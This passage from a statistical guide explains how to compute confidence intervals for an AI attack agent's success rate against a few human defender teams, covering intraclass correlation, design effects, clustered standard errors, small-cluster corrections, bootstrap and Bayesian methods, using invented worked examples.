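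If the profiles make little difference, all five will succeed against the same teams and fail against the same teams, which the laboratory can check with a table of successes by profile and team. It can add models from different developers and scaffolds written by different people, or say that it tested one attacker with five sets of instructions. Models from different companies may still resemble one another because they may have learned from much of the same public writing about hacking. The laboratory should also record the exact model version for every run, since an update halfway through would change all the later runs together.

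### Looking for order and session effects

Two simple graphs can reveal many of these problems. One plots the outcomes in run order, separately for each team, and the other shows the success rate in each session. The ADS-24 researchers published plots of their scores over time, with and without simulated employees.

Suppose the agent succeeded in 12 of 20 runs against team B, with 5, 4, 2 and 1 successes in four successive sessions of five runs. If the order of the runs made no difference, a trend at least this steep, up or down, would appear about 7 times in 1,000 (an exact calculation on these invented figures). The overall success rate of 60% then describes team B poorly, because the team lost every run in the first session and only one in the last. The laboratory should publish the four session results and look for an explanation, such as a new alert rule. It should not discard the later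 sessions merely because they lower the average.

A flat graph is weaker evidence. If the agent's true success rate fell steadily from 70% in the first session to 50% in the fourth, a standard trend test on 20 runs would detect the fall only about one time in ten. Even if all five teams had the same decline, a test on their 100 runs together would detect it only about a third of the time. These figures are approximate and apply to the invented design, but they show why a laboratory should randomise the order from the start rather than rely on finding problems afterwards.

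Recording when defenders respond usually gives more information than recording only whether they stop the attack. A yes-or-no record would have missed the 7-second response at Locked Shields. Evaluators should take these times from system logs, because busy defenders don't record them reliably. In Maennel's example, the team reported its first suspicion at 09:00, but the scoring system showed that somebody had already stopped a fuel spill at 07:44.

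Neither graph will show a fault that was present in every run. For several rounds of the Swedish experiments, Lore did not work properly, and the researchers credited its poor results to their defenders. They discovered the fault only when they tried a defender that did nothing and saw it do very well. From then on, they began each day with a calibration run, in which Lore attacked an undefended network to confirm that it still succeeded.

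## Calculating how many independent trials the runs are worth

After the laboratory removes the similarity caused by its own procedures, 20 runs against one team are still alike because they face the same defenders. The laboratory can measure this similarity and calculate how many independent trials would give an equally precise success rate. For the five invented teams, 100 runs give a success rate as precise as about 14 independent trials would.

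### Luck and team strength

Outcomes vary partly because of luck within each run and partly because some teams are easier to beat. In the earlier population, half the teams are strong and lose 20% of the time, and half are weak and lose 70% of the time. The outcome of a single run against a randomly chosen team has a variance of 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. Every team's true rate is 25 percentage points from the 45% average, which accounts for 0.25² = 0.0625 of that variance. The remaining 0.185 is luck.

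The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between teams, here 0.0625 / 0.2475, or about 0.25. Ronald Fisher introduced it to study how much siblings resemble each other, according to *Bias-corrected estimator for intraclass correlation coefficient*. When each run either succeeds or fails, ρ is also how much more often another run against the same team succeeds after a success than after a failure. In this population, those success rates are 59% and 34%, a difference of 25 points.

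### The design effect

The outcome of a single run has variance V = p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate. Differences between teams account for ρV of this variance, and luck accounts for the remaining (1 − ρ)V.

Suppose the agent makes m runs against one team. Averaging them divides the luck by m, but leaves the team's strength untouched, because all m runs face it. The variance of one team's success rate is therefore

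ρV + (1 − ρ)V/m

Kerry (1998), in *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation*, gives the same expression for medical trials, with patients in place of runs. If the laboratory picks G teams independently and averages their rates, it divides this variance by G:

variance = [ρV + (1 − ρ)V/m] / G

Taking V/(Gm) outside the bracket leaves mρ + 1 − ρ inside, which is the same as 1 + (m − 1)ρ. So

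variance = p(1 − p)/(Gm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the bracket is the textbook variance for Gm independent trials. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies that variance. The survey statistician Leslie Kish named it in 1965. He also defined the effective sample size, which is the actual number of runs divided by the design effect:

effective sample size = Gm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

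If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and every run counts as an independent trial. If ρ is 1, all runs against a team end the same way, the design effect is m, and the effective sample size is the number of teams.

A small ρ can still greatly reduce the effective sample size when clusters are large, because the formula multiplies ρ by m − 1. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) describes a trial of whether doctors' advice increases condom use. The investigator used a standard calculation to find that 128 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and recruited four doctors with 32 patients each. With a ρ of only 0.017, the design effect was 1.53, so the 128 patients were worth 84 independent patients. The chance of detecting the effect fell to 61%, and a journal rejected the paper.

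Even the 61% chance assumes that the investigator already knew ρ. If the test had to estimate the variation between doctors from two doctors in each group, the same figures give a chance of only about 26%. To get back to 80%, the investigator could have recruited almost 80 patients for each of the four doctors, about 320 in all, or 160 patients spread over 16 doctors.

### Estimating ρ for the five teams

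The laboratory doesn't know the teams' true success rates, only the results of 20 runs against each, and those results would differ a little by chance even if all five teams were equally good. Analysis of variance separates real differences between teams from chance by comparing two mean squares. The between-team mean square measures how far the team rates lie from the overall 40%, and the within-team mean square measures how far single runs lie from their own team's rate. If the teams were equally good, the two would be about equal.

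| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between-team sum of squares | 20 × (0.40² + 0.20² + 0.05² + 0.20² + 0.35²) | 7.30 |
| Between-team mean square | 7.30 / (5 − 1) | 1.825 |
| Within-team sum of squares | 20 × (0.80×0.20 + 0.60×0.40 + 0.35×0.65 + 0.20×0.80 + 0.05×0.95) | 16.70 |
| Within-team mean square | 16.70 / (100 − 5) | 0.176 |
| ρ | (1.825 − 0.176) / (1.825 + 19 × 0.176) | 0.32 |
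| Design effect | 1 + 19 × 0.32 | 7.1 |
| Effective sample size | 100 / 7.1 | 14 |

The formula for ρ is standard. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* uses it for both continuous measurements and yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient had a foot examination. *Neighborhood clustering of non-communicable diseases* cites earlier work that found it performs well for both types.

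A shortcut gives a slightly different answer. The variance of the five team rates is 0.365 / 4 = 0.09125, so the variance of their average is 0.09125 / 5 = 0.01825. If the 100 runs were independent, the variance of the average would be 0.24 / 100 = 0.0024. The design effect is therefore 0.01825 / 0.0024 = 7.6, and the effective sample size is 100 / 7.6, or about 13.

Both methods give 0.01825 as the variance of the 40% success rate, but they give different variances for a single run. The shortcut uses 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which underestimates how much runs vary across the whole population. This is because 40% is the average of only these five teams, and any set of teams lies closer to its own average than to the average of all teams. The expected shortfall is exactly the variance of the estimated rate, so the corrected figure is 0.24 + 0.018 = 0.258. Analysis of variance gives the same total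 by adding its estimates of the variance between teams (0.082) and within them (0.176). Dividing 0.01825 by 0.258 / 100, the variance the success rate would have if all 100 runs were independent, gives 7.1.

Published studies use both methods. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for the Brazilian Multicenter Study on Preterm Birth (EMIP)* sets out Kish's version of ρ, which divides by the estimated total. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance* compares the variances directly, with n − 1 in place of n, which would give 7.5 here. Neither result is reliable to the decimal place, so the data support only an estimate of about 7. The corrected total of 0.258 is impossible, since the variance of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 0.25, and it comes out that high only because five teams are too few for a good estimate.

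### Why more runs stop helping

Dividing the top and bottom of the effective sample size by m gives

effective sample size = G / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

As m grows, (1 − ρ)/m shrinks towards zero, and the effective sample size rises towards a limit of G/ρ. For the five teams, that limit is 5 / 0.32, or about 16. If the laboratory doubles its runs from 100 to 200, the effective sample size rises only from 14.2 to 14.9. Engadget reported a cost of $168 for the median run on Zero Energy. At that price, the extra 100 runs would cost about $17,000 and add less than one independent trial.

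This table gives the effective sample size for five teams, with the design effect in brackets:

| ρ | 10 runs per team | 20 runs per team | 100 runs per team | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34 (1.45) | 51 (1.95) | 84 (5.95) | 100 |
| 0.1 | 26 (1.9) | 34 (2.9) | 46 (10.9) | 50 |
| 0.3 | 14 (3.7) | 15 (6.7) | 16 (30.7) | 17 |
| 1 | 5 (10) | 5 (20) | 5 (100) | 5 |

Extra runs per team are still worth adding if ρ is 0.05, but at 0.3, runs beyond the first ten per team add very little. Spreading the same number of runs over more teams works much better than adding runs per team. With ρ at 0.32, 100 runs are worth 14 independent trials when divided among five teams, 26 among ten teams and 44 among twenty.

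Evaluators of language models face the same limit when they ask a model the same question many times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Questions correspond to teams here, and ρ is exactly one third, close to the value for the five teams. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, four times by half, and six times by five ninths. No amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds.

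Real models can be far more repetitive than that. Didenko and colleagues asked 20 models each question 30 or 50 times in a test of cultural values and found ρ between 0.748 and 1.000, with a median of 0.985. Each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers, which were worth only 214 to 296 independent ones. Near-identical answers were expected because the models' temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was set to zero. Attack runs are probably less alike, since they last for hours and can go wrong in many ways. However, an agent that always wins or always loses against a given team would also have a ρ close to 1.

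Because of the ceiling, a laboratory can check whether its plan is feasible before it starts. In *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) consider a trial of support workers who encourage breastfeeding, in a region with 40 teams of midwives, 20 per arm. If women were assigned individually, the trial would need 385 in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%. With assignment by team, the trial is feasible only if each arm has more teams than 385 × ρ. If ρ is 0.005, that product is about 2, and 20 teams are more than enough. If ρ is 0.07, it is 27, and the trial can't detect the rise however many women each team recruits. The smallest rise it could detect would then be 12 points, with 189 women per team.

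The same check shows that five defender teams are too few for the precision the naive interval implies, which is 10 points either way on a 40% success rate. That precision requires about 92 independent trials. Multiplying 92 by the ρ of 0.32 gives 29.4, so the laboratory needs at least 30 teams even with unlimited runs, and 33 teams with 20 runs each.

Comparisons between groups of teams need even more teams. Suppose the laboratory compares five teams that have a new detection tool with five that don't. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* calculates that a trial with five clusters (here, teams) in each arm can't have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation if ρ is above 0.079, however large the clusters are. For success rates near 50%, half a standard deviation is a difference of about 25 points. Even if the tool cut the agent's success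 rate from 60% to 35%, the laboratory would probably miss the effect if ρ were near 0.32.

### How often a naive interval misses

With a design effect of 7, the true standard error is √7, or 2.65, times the naive one. The naive 95% interval therefore extends only 1.96 / 2.65 = 0.74 true standard errors each way. If the estimates are normally distributed, that interval contains the true value only about 54% of the time.

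If the agent's true success rate among teams like these were exactly 50%, a test at the usual 5% level that treated runs as independent would wrongly report a difference from 50% about 46% of the time.

Smaller design effects do less harm. The naive interval contains the true value about 83% of the time with a design effect of 2, and 74% with a design effect of 3. But the design effect grows with the number of runs per team, so coverage falls as a laboratory keeps attacking the same teams, because the interval narrows while the estimate hardly improves. With 100 runs per team and ρ still at 0.32, the design effect is about 33 and coverage falls to 27%.

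Miller measured how much clustering matters in published tests of Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, a design effect of 9.3. On MGSM, which poses the same mathematics problems in several languages, the ratio was 1.88 and the design effect 3.5. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. The number of questions alone does not predict these differences.

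### How far to trust an estimate of ρ

Five teams give a very rough estimate of ρ, however many runs the laboratory makes against each. For the invented data, a standard confidence interval for ρ, based on the ratio of the two mean squares, runs from about 0.11 to 0.81. The 100 runs could therefore be worth anywhere from 6 to 32 independent trials. This range is approximate, because the method assumes normally distributed variation but the outcomes are yes or no.

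So the laboratory can't fix its naive interval by replacing 100 with 14 in the textbook formula. That would give about 14% to 66%, which is still narrower than the 2% to 78% calculated from the five team rates, because the calculation ignores the uncertainty in ρ.

An estimate of ρ near zero is weak evidence that clusters can be ignored. Suppose the true ρ is 0.1 and the laboratory again makes 20 runs against each of five teams. By an approximate calculation, its estimate would be zero or below about 13% of the time. An estimate is negative when the team rates are closer together than chance alone would usually make them, and most analysts then report it as zero. A test for differences between teams at the 5% level would miss them about 45% of the time. The design effect would still be 2.9, and a naive interval would cover the true rate only 75% of the time.

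In an editorial, Zyzanski (2004) warned that even small correlations can undermine a conventional analysis when clusters are large. With a ρ of 0.02 and 500 runs per team, for example, the design effect is about 11.

A tiny ρ does little harm when clusters are small. *Appropriate statistical methods for analysing partially nested randomised controlled trials* simulated trials in which only one of the two groups was clustered. With ρ at 0.01, ignoring the clusters raised the rate of false positives from the intended 5% to an average of 6.1%, and to 5.6% when clusters had ten members or fewer. An evaluator could accept errors of that size, but would first need to know that ρ was about 0.01, which data from five teams can't establish.

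Evaluators can't use a small value of ρ from medicine either. *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation from primary care research to inform study design* (2004) estimated ρ for 1,039 variables in 31 studies and found a median of 0.010, with a range of 0 to 0.840. In cyber evaluations, ρ is likely to be much larger because the defenders directly affect whether an intrusion succeeds, whereas a patient's blood pressure depends only slightly on which doctor they see.

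An estimate of ρ for one agent also doesn't carry over to another. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* points out that ρ for a yes-or-no outcome depends on how common the outcome is, and recommends estimating it separately in each arm of a trial. Large differences between teams may appear when an agent succeeds 40% of the time, but not when a much stronger agent beats nearly all of them. If an agent wins every run against every team, the outcomes don't vary and ρ is undefined. Some software may then report zero, but you can't tell from the data whether the runs were independent.

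The laboratory should keep the team as its unit of analysis whatever the value of ρ. It should also publish its estimate of ρ with an interval and show how the effective sample size would change under other plausible values. Later evaluators could then combine such estimates to plan their own studies instead of guessing ρ.

### Unequal numbers of runs

Teams rarely end up with exactly equal numbers of runs. Some runs crash, one team has to leave early, and another is so easy to beat that the laboratory fits in more attacks. Hemming and colleagues adjust the design effect for this with the coefficient of variation (cv), which is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their average, m̄:

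design effect ≈ 1 + [(cv² + 1)m̄ − 1]ρ

Suppose the laboratory makes 60 runs against team A and 10 against each of the others. The average is still 20, but the standard deviation is also 20, so cv is 1. With ρ at 0.32, the design effect rises from 7.1 to 13.5, and the 100 runs are worth only about 7 independent trials.

Most of this loss comes from giving team A 60% of the weight in the average. If the laboratory instead calculates each team's success rate and takes the plain average of the five rates, the runs are worth about 13 independent trials, nearly as many as with equal numbers of runs per team.

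Unequal numbers of runs per team also change the estimate. If the five teams kept the same success rates as before, pooling all the runs would give 60%, because team A loses most often and supplies most of the runs. The plain average of the team rates would still be 40%. An evaluator who wants to know how well the agent does against a typical team needs the plain average, and should fix the number of runs per team in advance so that easy opponents don't get more runs.

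## Computing a confidence interval from a few defender teams

The laboratory can't get a reliable confidence interval from the effective sample size of 14, because that number depends on ρ, and five teams are too few to estimate ρ precisely. A clustered standard error doesn't require an estimate of ρ, and it works for any pattern of correlation among runs against the same team.

### The clustered standard error

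Miller gives a formula for language model tests in which the questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. In terms of attack runs, it is

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of runs, sᵢ is the outcome of run i (1 for an intrusion, 0 for a failure), s̄ is the overall success rate and SE₀ is the naive standard error. The sum covers every pair of different runs against the same team and counts each pair in both orders.

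With an overall success rate of 40%, a pair of successes adds 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to the sum, a pair of failures adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and a pair with one of each subtracts 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the runs are independent, these contributions cancel on average, leaving the naive standard error. If runs against the same team tend to end the same way, the sum is positive and the standard error is larger.

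| Defender team | Intrusions out of 20 | Sum over pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 57.6 |
| B | 12 | 10.4 |
| C | 7 | −3.6 |
| D | 4 | 12.0 |
| E | 1 | 45.6 |
| All | 40 | 122.0 |

Nearly all of the total comes from teams A and E, where most runs within each team ended the same way. Team C's sum is slightly negative because its success rate is close to the average and its runs had mixed outcomes. Dividing 122 by 100² gives 0.0122. Adding the naive variance of 0.0024 gives 0.0146, and the square root is 0.121, or 12.1 percentage points.

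A quicker way to get the same number is to use the team totals. At the average rate, each team would have had 8 intrusions, so the totals differ from the average by 8, 4, −1, −4 and −7. The squares of these differences add up to 146, and 146 / 100² is 0.0146. The individual runs affect the result only through the five team totals.

Multiplying the clustered standard error by 1.96, as Miller does, gives a 95% interval of about 16% to 64%. The clustered standard error is about 2.5 times the naive one. That is within the range Miller found in 2024, but his ratios came from question sets, not attacks.

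Miller's question sets also had far more clusters than any test of defender teams. DROP has 588 passages, RACE-H has 1,045, and MGSM has 250 problems. Miller gives no adjustment for a small number of clusters because the formula doesn't need one when there are hundreds. The interval of 16% to 64% comes from only five teams, so without an adjustment it is too narrow.

### Correcting for a small number of teams

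One reason is that the formula compares each team with the average of the same five teams, which makes the spread look too small. With G clusters of equal size, the formula's variance estimate averages (G − 1)/G of the true variance, which is 80% for five teams and 50% for two. Multiplying the estimate by G/(G − 1) removes this bias. For the five teams, this correction raises the variance from 0.0146 to 0.01825 and the standard error from 12.1 to 13.5 points.

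The other reason is that an estimate of spread from five teams is very uncertain. If team rates follow a normal distribution, even the corrected standard error will be less than half its true size about 9% of the time. The multiplier of 1.96 is right only when the standard error is known almost exactly. Student's t distribution gives a larger multiplier that allows for this uncertainty and depends on the degrees of freedom, which are the number of clusters minus one. Five teams give 4 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.776, so the interval is 40% plus or minus 37.5 points, or about 2% to 78%.

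This is the interval that the laboratory would get by ignoring the runs and treating the five team rates as five measurements. The algebra is short. If every team faces m runs, a team with success rate p_g is m(p_g − s̄) intrusions away from the average. Squaring these differences, adding them up and dividing by n², which is G²m², cancels the m²:

variance = Σ (p_g − s̄)² / G²

Multiplying by G/(G − 1) gives

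variance = Σ (p_g − s̄)² / [G(G − 1)]

which is the ordinary squared standard error of an average of G numbers. So anybody who has the five rates can check the interval with a pocket calculator.

This table shows the effect of each adjustment. The last column gives the share of intervals that would contain the true average rate, assuming equal numbers of runs and normally distributed team rates.

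| Calculation | Standard error | Multiplier | Interval | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered formula as written | 12.1 points | 1.96 | 16% to 64% | 85% |
| With G/(G − 1) | 13.5 points | 1.96 | 14% to 66% | 88% |
| With G/(G − 1) and t | 13.5 points | 2.776 | 2% to 78% | 95% |

Under the same assumptions, the unadjusted formula's coverage is about 90% with 10 teams, 93% with 20 and 94% with 50. This fits the guidance from Cameron and Miller (2015), who write in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* that there is no clear definition of "few" clusters. For clusters of equal size, it can mean fewer than 20 or fewer than 50, depending on the situation. They add that the G/(G − 1) factor usually reduces the downward bias in regressions without eliminating it. For a plain average over equally large clusters, the factor removes the bias in the variance completely.

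Later work is more cautious about any fixed threshold for the number of clusters. Cameron and Miller (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that the "few clusters" problem can occur even with many clusters. In *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, MacKinnon (2025) says we can't know when there are enough clusters, because several other features of the data also matter. One is unequal cluster sizes, which *Pitfalls When Estimating Treatment Effects Using Clustered Data* identifies as a cause of standard errors that are too small.

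The t interval also has a weakness that more runs per team can't fix. Suppose the agent always beats one team in ten and never beats the rest, so its true average success rate is 10%. Five teams picked at random will all be unbeatable 59% of the time. The laboratory then has five rates of 0%, a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. The t interval works well when team rates are spread fairly evenly, as in the earlier example, but badly when most of them are 0% or 100%.

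### Flipping the signs of whole teams

Economists with few clusters often use the wild cluster bootstrap, which replaces the t distribution with one built from the data. A bootstrap creates artificial data sets from the real one to see how much an estimate would vary. The wild cluster version tests a proposed value for the average success rate, say 10%, as follows.

1. Subtract 10% from the outcome of every run.
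2. For each team, toss a coin. On heads, leave all of that team's differences alone. On tails, reverse the sign of all of them.
3. Add 10% back to get an artificial data set, and calculate its average and clustered standard error.
4. Divide the distance between the artificial average and 10% by that standard error.
5. Repeat for many sets of coin tosses. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets in which this ratio is at least as large, in either direction, as in the real data.

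Each coin toss applies to a whole team, so the artificial data preserve the similarity between runs against the same team. To get a 95% interval, the laboratory repeats the test for every possible average and keeps the averages with a p-value above 0.05.

Five teams give only 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of tosses, so the laboratory can try them all. The team rates differ from 10% by 70, 50, 25, 10 and −5 points. Only four of the 32 sets give an average at least as far from 10% as the observed average, so the p-value is 4/32 = 0.125.

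No proposed value can get a p-value below 0.0625. The set in which every coin lands heads is the real data, and the set in which every coin lands tails is its mirror image, equally far from the proposed value in the other direction. Both always count toward the p-value, so it is at least 2/32. Even a proposed average of 0% gets 0.0625, although the agent broke in 40 times. The test therefore can't reject any value at the 5% level, and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 100%.

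The smallest possible p-value falls to 2/64 = 0.031 with six teams and 2/256 = 0.008 with eight, so a laboratory needs at least six teams to use this test at the 5% level and at least eight at the 1% level. Some versions multiply each team's differences by one of six values instead of flipping signs. With five teams, this gives 7,776 patterns and finer p-values, but the data still come from only five teams.

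The test is more useful at a slightly lower confidence level. A proposed average below 5% or above 80% has a p-value of 0.0625, because all five team rates lie on the same side of it, and any value in between has a p-value of at least 0.125. The range of the team rates, 5% to 80%, is therefore a 93.75% confidence interval for the average. This assumes that team rates are spread symmetrically around their average. The same range is also a 93.75% confidence interval for the median team's rate, without that assumption. Each team has an even chance of being above the median, so the chance that all five land on the same side of it is 2/32, or 6.25%.

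*Pitfalls When Estimating Treatment Effects Using Clustered Data* concludes that wild bootstrap methods generally perform better than t-tests but can be very misleading. When only a few clusters receive a treatment, the version of the bootstrap that is usually best almost never finds an effect, and other versions find effects far too often. A laboratory that gives a new detection tool to one of five defender teams has this problem, because only one cluster is treated.

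### A Bayesian model of the teams

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. It then gives more weight to the values that best predict the data. The result is a credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the prior and the model are right.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared such a method with clustered standard errors on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the 1.96.) In the simulation, an AI model has an overall success rate θ, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each cluster's own success rate is drawn from a beta distribution (a distribution over values from 0 to 1) with average θ and a spread that shrinks as a second number, d, grows. The model then succeeds on each question in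 the cluster with that probability.

The simulation drew 100 values of θ and generated 200 data sets for each value at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions, or 80,000 data sets in all. It counted how often each method's interval contained the true θ, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. In small samples, intervals based on standard errors contained θ too rarely, whether or not the standard errors allowed for clustering. Only the Bayesian method that modeled clusters had the right coverage at every size.

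The method takes only a few lines of Python. The code draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior, weights each pair by the probability that it would produce the observed number of successes in every cluster, and resamples the pairs according to those weights. The interval is the middle 95% of the resampled θ values. For the five defender teams, an approximate calculation gives an interval of about 21% to 68%.

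The simulation favoured the Bayesian method because the simulated data came from the same priors that the method assumed. Bowyer and colleagues partly addressed this in an appendix, where they generated data with other distributions of θ and with θ fixed at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. Coverage stayed close to the target. They did not vary the distribution of d, and nobody knows d for defender teams.

The choice of prior for d matters because d determines ρ, which equals 1/(1 + d) in this model. Their prior puts half its weight on values of ρ above 0.59 and gives a ρ below 0.1 only about once in 8,000 draws. The simulation therefore provides almost no evidence about weakly clustered data. The choice also changes the interval for the five teams, which is about 21% to 61% with ρ fixed at 0.2 and about 22% to 74% with ρ fixed at two thirds. An evaluator who uses this method should publish the interval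 under at least two priors for d.

The t interval on the cluster averages is an old and easy frequentist method (one that uses no prior), so Bowyer and colleagues also go too far when they say that, to their knowledge, no such method is readily available for clustered data of this kind. Their test of clustered data did not include it. They did try a t interval when comparing two models on independent questions, and it had better coverage than the usual interval, but they rejected it because it was more than 100 percentage points wide with very few questions. An interval of 2% to 78% is more useful than that, but it is wide enough to make their complaint understandable.

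The t interval is wider than it needs to be. It extends equally far in both directions, and its lower end of 2% is hard to believe. If 2% of teams lost every run and the rest lost none, five random teams would average a loss rate of 40% or more only about 4 times in 1,000. An adapted form of Wilson's interval avoids such an implausible lower end. It replaces the number of runs with the effective sample size, which is 13 by the variance shortcut, and replaces 1.96 with the t multiplier of 2.776. For the five teams this gives about 14% to 74%, and it can never extend below 0% or above 100%.

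The methods give these 95% intervals for the same 100 runs. All of them are calculations on the invented data.

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Naive | 30% to 50% |
| Clustered standard error × 1.96 | 16% to 64% |
| Bayesian model with clusters | 21% to 68% |
| Wilson's interval, adapted for clusters | 14% to 74% |
| t interval on the five team rates | 2% to 78% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap with sign flips | 0% to 100% |

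The laboratory should choose its method before it sees the results, since it could otherwise pick the interval it likes. The t interval is a sensible default because it needs no prior and readers can reproduce it from the five rates. If most teams are likely to win or lose nearly every time, the Bayesian model is better.

### Which level to cluster at

Runs are often grouped at several levels, for example with five runs in a session, four sessions per team, and several teams per security contractor. The general rule is to cluster at the highest level that the runs share and that the claim generalises over. For a claim about defender teams, that level is the team.

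Clustering by team also accounts for correlation between runs at any level below the team. The formula sums over every pair of runs against the same team, so it allows for tired analysts, a new alert rule or any other pattern within the team's 20 runs, even if the laboratory doesn't know what the pattern is.

Clustering at too low a level is a common mistake. Cameron and Miller warn against clustering on combinations such as state and year, which assumes that results from one state in different years are independent. An evaluator would make the same mistake by treating each session with each team as a cluster, which at four sessions per team would give 20 clusters instead of five. If each team's intrusions were evenly distributed over its sessions, the uncorrected standard error would fall from 12 points to about 6. The laboratory would gain this precision only by assuming that team A's results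 on Tuesday are independent of its results on Wednesday.

Clustering at too high a level causes a different problem. Suppose teams A and B work for one contractor and teams C, D and E for another, and the laboratory wants to write about contractors in general. The two clusters have success rates of 70% and 20%. The corrected standard error is 24 points, and with 1 degree of freedom the t multiplier is 12.7, so the interval extends about 305 points either side of 40%. The calculation is correct, but two contractors are too few to support a general claim.

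Cameron and Miller describe this as a trade-off between bias and variability, and they know of no formal test that settles it. They report a consensus for using larger clusters until there are too few. They also think it reasonable to try progressively broader clusters and stop when the standard error no longer changes much. That advice suits a survey of people in 50 states, but with five teams the standard errors are so noisy that two of them may agree by luck. Evaluators therefore have to choose the clustering level based on the claim they are making.

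Teams and networks may also cross, meaning that every team defends every network. Suppose the 20 runs against each team consisted of five on each of four networks:

| Defender team | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 16 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 40 |

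Two runs can now resemble each other because they faced the same team or because they took place on the same network. Cameron and Miller give a formula for this:

variance = (variance clustered by team) + (variance clustered by network) − (variance clustered by team and network together)

The third term is subtracted because pairs of runs that share both a team and a network are counted in both of the first two terms. With the G/(G − 1) factor in each term, the variance is 0.01825 + 0.00827 − 0.00547 = 0.02105, and the standard error is 14.5 points. The degrees of freedom are one less than the smaller number of clusters, so four networks give 3. The t multiplier is then 3.18, and the interval runs from −6% to 86%, or 0% to 86% once the lower limit is cut off at zero.

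The laboratory needs this wider interval only for a claim about other teams on other networks. If it limits the claim to these four networks, it can cluster by team alone and keep the interval of 2% to 78%. The two-way formula needs many teams and many networks. With few, it can produce a negative variance, a sign that the data can't support the calculation.

### Software

Inspect, UK AISI's framework for running AI evaluations, can calculate most of these intervals. According to *Scoring Metrics*, most of Inspect's scoring functions come with a standard error by default, but the evaluator has to request a clustered one by naming the label that identifies the cluster. An evaluator who labels each run with its team can write `stderr(cluster="team")`.

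UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* describes two more functions, which calculate intervals. With the same cluster label, ci() calculates a t interval with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. ci_wilson() calculates the adapted Wilson interval and requires at least two clusters. It is further evidence that frequentist methods for clustered data are available.

The interval also depends on how the laboratory enters its data. Inspect lets an evaluator repeat each test item and by default averages the repeats before calculating anything else. If each team is one item with 20 repeats, ci() receives five averages and produces the 2% to 78% interval without a cluster label. If each run is a separate item, or the laboratory switches off the averaging, ci() receives 100 outcomes and produces the naive interval unless the laboratory supplies a cluster label.

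Evaluators should be careful with ci_wilson() when the agent never succeeds or always does. It can't estimate the effective sample size then, so it uses the actual number of runs. If all 100 runs against five teams failed, the upper limit would be 7% at most. Counting the five teams as five trials gives an upper limit of 52%. The right limit is somewhere between the two and depends on ρ, which evaluators can't estimate from these data.

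A second tool, evalci, is a Python library that Chandrahas (2026) published for comparing language models. Its cluster_ci function resamples whole clusters with replacement and recalculates the average each time. There are 3,125 equally likely ways to draw five teams from five, and the middle 95% of their averages runs from 17% to 64%. This interval is almost the same as the uncorrected clustered interval and is too narrow for the same reasons. Chandrahas checked the library's bootstrap intervals on 200 synthetic data sets but reports no check with few clusters. The library's sign-flip test for comparing two models tries every pattern of sign flips when there are 12 or fewer items, so with five teams its p-value also can't go below 0.0625.

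Bowyer and colleagues offer their Bayesian methods as a Python library called bayes_evals. The priors are worth checking before use, especially the one for how much clusters differ.

An evaluator can check whether any of these tools includes the G/(G − 1) factor by entering the data for the five invented teams. The clustered standard error will be 13.5 points if the tool includes the factor and 12.1 points if it doesn't. The test takes about a minute and is useful for Inspect, whose function descriptions don't specify whether the factor is included.

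## Comparing two success rates from the same matches: a published experiment recalculated

An interval of 2% to 78% for a single success rate is too wide to be very useful. But evaluators often want to compare two rates, such as those of two agents, or of attack and defence. If both rates come from the same defender teams, the comparison can be far more precise than either rate. A strong team holds both agents back, so its strength cancels out when evaluators subtract one rate from the other.

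### When sharing defenders helps

The variance of the difference between two estimated rates, A and B, is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if teams that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for the other. If the two agents face different teams, picked independently, the covariance is zero and the two variances add.

Suppose the invented laboratory tests two rival agents, P and Q, against the same five teams, with 20 runs per agent against each team:

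| Defender team | Original agent | Rival P | Rival Q | P minus original | Q minus original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 30% | +10 | −50 |
| B | 60% | 95% | 50% | +35 | −10 |
| C | 35% | 60% | 70% | +25 | +35 |
| D | 20% | 45% | 65% | +25 | +45 |
| E | 5% | 10% | 85% | +5 | +80 |
| Average | 40% | 60% | 60% | +20 | +20 |
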